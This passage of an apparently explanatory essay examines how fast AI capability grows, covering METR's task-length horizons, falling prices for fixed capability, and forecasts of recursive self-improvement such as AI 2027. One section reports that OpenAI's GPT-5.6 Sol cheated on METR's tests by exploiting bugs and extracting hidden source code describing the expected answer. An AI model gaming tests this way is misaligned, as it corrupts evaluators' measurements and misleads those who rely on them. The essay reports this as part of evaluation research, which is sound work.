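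A system can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours takes, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o had a five-minute horizon and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 60-minute one, so the fastest growth in METR's series came in the range where longer tasks were barely more difficult. If Fithian is right, the 89-day doubling time partly reflects easy gains that later models can't repeat. The 113-day doubling time measured in 2025 may then be a better guide, though it is based on only two models.

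### One model's horizon under several methods

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its January figures. Its fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it has little effect on a doubling time measured over six or more doublings. Other choices in the analysis have a larger effect on the estimate for a single model, particularly one that can already do most of the tasks.

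Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was such a model. METR estimated its horizon in several ways.

| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| As if it had passed every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task length | 5 h 20 min |

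The second row is the oddest, because removing the model's failures on very short tasks reduces its horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so a failure on one flattens the fitted curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve falls more steeply and reaches 50% at a shorter length. When METR tested different curves on tasks they had not been fitted to, the best was a logistic with the same slope for every model, which also gave Opus 4.6 a shorter horizon than the standard method.

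The adjustment for task length is needed because the lengths themselves are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest lengths are therefore probably overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. The adjustment involves adding more noise, measuring the effect and extrapolating backwards, but METR warns against relying on its exact results.

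The private-task figure shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon. About 15% of the tasks have public descriptions and solutions. Excluding these tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, but changed most other models' horizons by only 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6 did particularly well on five public machine-learning tasks that reward optimisation. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

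The underlying problem is a shortage of long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. None took more than 30 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours on this set unreliable.

### Checking the trends against later models

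Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5. If the horizon had grown from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes at the rate seen since 2019, it would have reached about 7 hours by then. The rate since 2023 gives about 8 hours, and the rate since 2024 about 9½. The standard estimate of 12 hours is above all three projections, while the estimate from private tasks is close to the lowest. The interval of 5 to 66 hours includes all these figures.

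METR's test results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were even less informative. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

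- as failures, METR's usual practice, about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40;
- left out, 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400;
- as successes, more than 270 hours.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. The three trends, extended from Opus 4.5 to the date of METR's report, reach about 11, 17 and 28 hours. Someone could therefore cite METR's first figure to support the 197-day doubling time, or its second to argue that progress was faster than even the 89-day one. METR judged from other tests and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

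### Success at 80%, and ordinary work

An even chance of success is too low for many uses. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon, h, divided by 4^(1/β), or about a tenth of h for recent models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon on the older task set is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as for older models.

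If tasks were series of steps that were each equally likely to fail, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, and because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve of success rate against task length. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could as much as double recent models' 80% horizons.

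METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so requiring a higher success rate changes the length of the horizon much more than its doubling time. If the horizon for reliable performance is a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, models reach reliable performance on tasks of a given length 3.3 doublings after they reach a 50% success rate. That lag is about ten months with a doubling time of 89 days and almost 22 months with one of 197 days.

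The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months, which raises growth over two years from eightfold to about 34-fold. These independent measurements also support rapid growth, and both the institute and METR revised their estimates toward faster doubling. But cybersecurity tasks, like METR's, usually have an answer that a computer can check.

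AI appears much less capable in records of ordinary work than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own staff had given to AI. He found 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates derived from METR's tasks were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

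Some gap between Naam's figures and METR's was predictable, because a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast as the people whose work METR times. The same work therefore counts as a shorter task inside a company. But Naam's figures are lower than this difference alone explains. METR itself had found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

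The gap in level matters less to a forecaster than whether the two measures grow at the same rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam saw no growth in OpenAI's first data, which covered January to July 2026. In the longer series OpenAI published in November, he finds some growth between June and October, but far less than METR's trend implies.

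This is the best evidence against a short doubling time for useful research work, but it covers less than a year at one company. Staff also choose what to delegate, so if they gave better models harder tasks of the same length, success rates could stay level while the models improved.

METR's latest tests are consistent with Naam's argument. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks much longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.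 Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Developers can train a model by trial and error when software can check each answer, but a choice of research direction is much harder to check. A doubling time measured on checkable tasks may therefore describe the capabilities that current training improves fastest.

### Acceleration measured in index points

The Epoch index can't supply a doubling time, but it can show whether progress has sped up, if each point represents about the same amount of progress across the scale. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, which draw mostly on programming and mathematics, but none on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve without outside tools. The WeirdML V2 series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so Epoch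 AI could have missed a real acceleration.

Forecasters also convert index points into task lengths. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. The conversion is based on models that METR has tested, so any problem with METR's tasks also affects it. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is longer than any task in METR's January set.

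METR found that Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, including results for unreleased models, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the conversion to task length stayed the same, the doubling time would have fallen by almost half.

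METR's broader estimate of the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance with research, but with great uncertainty. It also warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast by comparison.

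Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts METR's conclusion but says that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors.) Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that moves from second place to first can improve faster than the best available system does.

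### The falling price of a fixed capability

A researcher can avoid the problem of scale by choosing one level of performance and tracking how many dollars or arithmetic operations it takes to reach it. Both quantities have a true zero, so their halving times are well defined even if nobody can say what twice the capability would be.

In 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of several tests. That price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year in *The Price of Progress*.

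Prices also fall when sellers accept smaller margins or chips get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues therefore looked separately at open-weight models, which many companies compete to host, and divided out the decline in hardware prices. The remaining gain was about threefold a year in algorithmic efficiency, the performance that a given amount of computation produces. This matches Epoch's estimate of how fast training methods improve.

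| What falls | Fall a year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a given score, Epoch's fastest case | 900-fold | 5 weeks |
| Price of a given score, Epoch's slowest case | 9-fold | 3.8 months |
| Price of a given score, Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| Computation for a given result, both estimates | 3-fold | 7.6 months |

The lower estimates are roughly consistent. If compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the cost of a given result falls about 4.5-fold a year, just below the range that Gundlach and colleagues found for prices. Shrinking profit margins could account for the difference. Epoch's 900-fold case is hard to explain this way and probably reflects rapid progress on one test more than a general fall in the cost of intelligence.

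The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows the effect of better methods more clearly. Volunteers compete to train the same small language model to the same standard on the same hardware in the least time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold gain made in 82 steps. The time has therefore halved about every five months. Volunteers could test ideas cheaply because the model is small, and some of their tricks may not work on large models.

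METR used the speedrun to compare how much AI systems and people can achieve for the same money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which both produce the same improvement, and AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail. It let six models spend up to $10,000 a run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the record by about 1% and 1.5%, respectively. These results can't yet give a doubling time, because growth from a starting value of $0 can't be measured in doublings.

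## Forecasts in which AI research shortens the doubling time

A forecast with a constant doubling time depends only on the date. Several researchers have instead tried to model what causes progress. AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, so better systems may bring the next improvement sooner. If this feedback is strong enough, each doubling takes less time than the last. Estimates of the feedback's strength fall on both sides of that threshold, and the most careful calibration so far falls below it.

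### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvested intelligence

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much further improvement a given improvement in intelligence would produce.

He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k, and the reaction levels off if k is below 1 and keeps growing if it is above 1. The Chicago reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled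 every tenth of a second. The doubling time therefore depends on the delay in the feedback loop as well as on the loop's strength.

Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI. If each linear gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, as Felten argued from chess, self-improvement fizzles out. If AI behaves like the rest of the economy, which has long reinvested its gains and grown roughly exponentially, growth speeds up gradually. He supported the third possibility, an explosion, with an argument from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the previous step, so greater intelligence apparently did not become exponentially harder to produce. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could.

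Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart continued at the same pace after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil suggested that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. He thought Moore's law should be "a function of the engineers", so faster engineers should shorten the doubling time, at least if their laboratory equipment could keep up.

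That is a good reason not to extend a trend produced by human researchers into a period when machines do the research, but it isn't enough to estimate how much the trend would change. Yudkowsky listed many growth curves with different shapes, from chess ratings to scientific papers, and warned against picking whichever curve fits one's existing beliefs. He wanted models of the underlying causes, with assumptions that could be tested against history.

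### Davidson's model and the software loop

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson built a model centered on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. As effective compute grows in the model, AI can do a larger share of the economy's cognitive tasks, including chip design and AI research, and this makes both compute and efficiency grow faster. Rising investment adds to the effect.

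Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. In his central case, he assumed that the second needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and would cover that gap in 3.4 years without any feedback. Davidson's median was about three years. The size of the gap was largely a judgement, though, and a millionfold gap would take 5.1 years at the same growth rate.

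His later work focuses on software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes a loop in which AI writes better AI software from slower loops that involve designing and producing chips. The software loop could be the fastest because it needs no new factories. Davidson, now at Forethought, says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today. A company with equally capable AI could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

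Progress then accelerates only if r, the returns to research, is above 1 for AI software. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. According to 董's Chinese-language account, *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper cites central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If AI took over all the research and returns stayed similar, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

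The table shows how different values of r would affect the doubling time of efficiency if AI supplied all research effort in proportion to its own efficiency, researchers didn't duplicate one another's work, and efficiency initially grew threefold a year.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Progress is ten times as fast after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | never |
| 1.0 | the same | never |
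| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4.9 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 1.7 years |

On these assumptions, only the top of the range comes close to a year and a half. The table leaves out any immediate jump when millions of artificial researchers start work, and such a jump would bring the date forward. Even so, a value of 1.2 implies a few years of noticeable acceleration while 1.9 implies an abrupt change, and the data can't show which is right.

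In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill give a range of estimates for r that includes values above and below 1, and they distrust the inputs. For language models, they measured research effort by counting published papers on natural language processing. That count misses ideas from other parts of AI, and papers are a rough guide to effort in any case. They think experts disagree about a software explosion mainly because the evidence is so weak.

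### Researchers also need chips

A million artificial researchers would still have to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, while most of the rest went to experiments.

The simplest case shows how much this could matter. Suppose research effort is

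labour^s · experimental compute^(1−s),

where s is between 0 and 1. With a fixed supply of chips, doubling the labour multiplies effort by only 2^s, so the r that governs the software loop is s times the original figure. If s is one half, estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.6 to 0.95, and the loop fizzles. (This assumes the original estimates describe what happens when labour and compute grow together.) Under this formula, extra researchers at least always help. If every idea needs a fixed amount of experimenting, they eventually contribute nothing.

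Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace experimental compute by looking at what companies bought as relative prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Among other problems, nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with the models they are meant to improve.

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Davidson considered this objection and the months it takes to train a model from scratch, and concluded that workarounds could still allow a runaway loop. One workaround is to experiment on small models. But a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that training methods had improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements appear only at large scale, experiments on small models won't reveal them, and better methods will be of limited use until someone buys the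 chips needed to use them.

The time needed for training also matters because, as Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time each generation of AI takes to build the next shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes three months and is four times as capable as the last on some suitable scale, capability doubles every six weeks. Larger improvements per generation would shorten the doubling time, but there would still be only four generations, and a finite number of doublings, each year.

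### AI 2027 and doublings that each take 10% less time

The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, its core assumption is that coding agents will speed up AI research and develop into research agents. An accompanying timelines model estimated when AI would match the best human programmers at AI companies. One of its methods extrapolated METR's time horizon, giving substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

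If the first doubling takes D months, n doublings take

10D · (1 − 0.9^n) months.

If the first doubling takes D months, the entire infinite series of doublings takes 10D months, because the curve is a hyperbola, with b about 0.15 in the general growth equation. The table assumes a starting horizon of one hour and a first doubling of six months.

| Doublings | Task length | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
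|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 32 hours | 30 months | 25 months |
| 8 | 256 hours | 48 months | 34 months |
| 11 | 2,048 hours, about a working year | 66 months | 41 months |
| 20 | a million hours, about 500 working years | 120 months | 53 months |
| unlimited | infinite | never | 60 months |

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. One of its main objections was that the shape of the curve largely determines the answer. In the table's example with shrinking doubling times, if AI started with a horizon of one second instead of one hour, 3,600 times shorter, it would reach year-long tasks after 55 months instead of 41. With constant doubling times, the same change would add almost six years. The forecast with shrinking doubling times therefore depends little on data about what today's systems can do.

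titotal also objected that the curve fitted past data badly. If the next doubling takes six months and each one is 10% shorter than the last, the previous 11 doublings should have taken about 11 years. On METR's average since 2019, they took about six. A first doubling of 3.3 months removes the mismatch, but it also brings the infinite horizon forward to late 2027.

Later data partly test that steeper version, which implies that the horizon should have grown about eightfold between February and November 2025, from 60 minutes to around 500. METR measured 320 minutes, while a constant doubling time of 197 days would have given about 160. The measurement falls between the two predictions and is too imprecise to confidently rule out either.

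Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted several of the criticisms and promised revisions. He and his colleagues still held that doubling times shrink, and they gave an argument that doesn't depend on the fit. An AI that can do everything people can do has no limit on the length of task it can complete, so its horizon is infinite. If such an AI ever exists, the horizon must become infinite at a finite date. They also thought that moving from month-long to year-long projects might require fewer new skills than moving from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take hours.

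This argument correctly shows that doubling times on METR's scale must shrink at some point if AI is to match people at everything. It doesn't show that the shrinking has begun, or that 10% is the right figure. It also doesn't show that research done by AI is the cause, because the horizon would become infinite in the same way if human researchers did all the work.

The group, now called the AI Futures Project, released a new model in December 2025. It represents programming labour, experimental compute and research judgement separately. It put full automation of coding roughly three years later than the April model had, mainly because the forecasters now expected less speed-up from AI before that point. They also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. The later dates and the grading both count against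 the original parameters, but one year of somewhat slower progress is weak evidence about a curve that was always expected to steepen later.

### A calibration of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a curve. They ask how much of an improvement in AI comes back as further improvement after one trip round the loop, holding human labour and compute constant. This is the product of three numbers:

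- the return to research, r;
- the percentage rise in research effort when AI capability rises by 1%;
- the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1.

They set r at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. To estimate the other two numbers, they measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Data on models and their training compute suggest that the third number is about 6.5 when capability is defined as the exponential of the index. (The choice of units cancels out in the product.) The loop therefore sustains itself if one more index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive for the loop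 to sustain itself.

They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, which is 9% per point over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

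The result is sensitive to r, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. The table shows the strength of the loop recalculated with one input changed at a time.

| Input | Strength of the loop (self-sustaining above 1) |
|---|---|
| As calibrated, with a fourfold gain | 0.56 |
| A twofold gain in productivity | 0.28 |
| r of 1.9, the top of the range in Chan and colleagues' paper | 1.07 |
| Efficiency growing tenfold a year, on another published estimate | 1.18 |

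The other errors mostly point the opposite way. The fourfold gain is self-reported and very likely too high; a survey of technical workers found a gain of 1.4- to 2-fold. The fourfold figure also applies only to people's own tasks. Research needs experimental compute as well, so total research effort rises by less. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, r is lower than it looks. On balance, a value below 1 seems more likely for the period since early 2025. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest data points may deserve more weight than the first.

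A loop below the threshold still shortens the doubling time. At a strength of 0.5, an improvement leads to further improvements half, a quarter and an eighth its size, and so on, so growth in budgets and staff has twice its direct effect on efficiency. The doubling time shrinks for a while and then settles at a new constant. If the strength keeps rising towards 1, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Several shorter doublings in a row would therefore not prove that the threshold had been crossed.

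### What the laboratories report

Companies report that AI is doing a quickly growing share of their research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

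The Anthropic figure implies a 35% rise in output if AI removes 26% of the work and people do the remaining 74% at their old speed. To double output, AI would have to do half the work or make people faster at the rest. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that its overall progress had shown no sustained twofold speed-up. METR later put the company's acceleration at between 1.3 and 3 times, so it is unclear whether that finding still holds.

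Other measures concern code output, which is a less direct sign of research progress because more code doesn't necessarily mean better research. 董 reports that AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code that each engineer merged per day. The same paper includes a more relevant comparison, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025.

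OpenAI's researchers are using more AI. A chart described by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, a researcher would spend about $150,000 over a working year. Researchers presumably spend this much because the agents are useful, but the money is also a large new research input, so some of any resulting progress would come from higher spending.

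Naam saw no growth in task length at OpenAI between January and July, although spending on agents was already rising. Harder tasks may have hidden some improvement, but the result still counts against the view that the loop is already strong.

Part of the answer may be that AI is good at only some kinds of research. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare a coding agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. The robot clears these quickly, but the rest of the harvest goes no faster. Agents' small gains in the NanoGPT speedrun fit this description.

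Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double, and the burst would then end. The doubling time could fall sharply during the burst, but a forecaster who extrapolated the shorter doubling time would be badly wrong.

A rapid acceleration is still possible. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham list the bottlenecks that could stall one and say that the evidence for any of them is not overwhelming. Chan and colleagues are more alarmed, but they too accept that hardware limits, work that resists automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). In a 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance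 that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave an 8% chance.

### The slower loop through the economy

More capable AI also earns money, which pays for chips and researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this feedback loop with the technological one. Together, the two loops can sustain acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, automating all software research and only 5% of work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Those six years would start only once software research is fully automated, which nobody has achieved.

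In work published in 2021, Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in American economic data. He reasoned that cheap computing can transform the whole economy only if buyers shift their spending towards goods that depend on computing, or if firms substitute information equipment for labour, so that capital takes a growing share of income and productivity accelerates. Most of his tests were negative, and the few positive ones showed changes so slow that they implied a singularity was many decades away.

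His data end before the present AI boom, but a recent survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is consistent with his findings. About nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. However, the economic loop can also run through the revenue and share sales of a few AI companies rather than the whole economy, and there it is plainly working. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. This loop can also shorten doubling times, but it does so by raising spending, and it stops when investors stop providing the money.

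### Separating AI research from higher spending

If the doubling time of METR's horizon fell from four months to two, that alone would not show that AI research was responsible, because budgets, staff and chips are also growing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues more generally that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that a self-amplifying loop can start before any acceleration is visible.

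The most direct check compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in all the inputs companies pay for. Cunningham and colleagues measure input growth as the average growth in human researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighted by share of spending. At present, efficiency and inputs both seem to grow about threefold a year, and the computation needed for a given result halves every 7.6 months. If that halving time fell to 3.8 months, higher spending could explain the change if inputs had started to grow ninefold a year, but not if they were still growing threefold. Outsiders can't do this calculation yet, because companies publish almost nothing about what they spend to run AI researchers.

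A cleaner test would be an experiment inside a company. Managers could randomly assign research teams to an older or a newer model, give both groups the same staff and computing budget, and measure how much each improves a training method. A gain of 15% or more for each index point would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition if r is about 1. For the loop to continue past one round, the improved methods would also have to work in full-sized models and make the next generation of models better at research.

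If companies ran short of money or electricity and capability then grew more slowly, spending had probably caused most of the earlier growth. The evidence that AI research shortens the doubling time would be strong if several successive doublings each took less time while staff, chips and budgets stayed level, and if this happened at more than one company and on tasks that developers had not trained their models for. A single fast doubling would not be enough, since one large discovery or one round of easy improvements could produce it.
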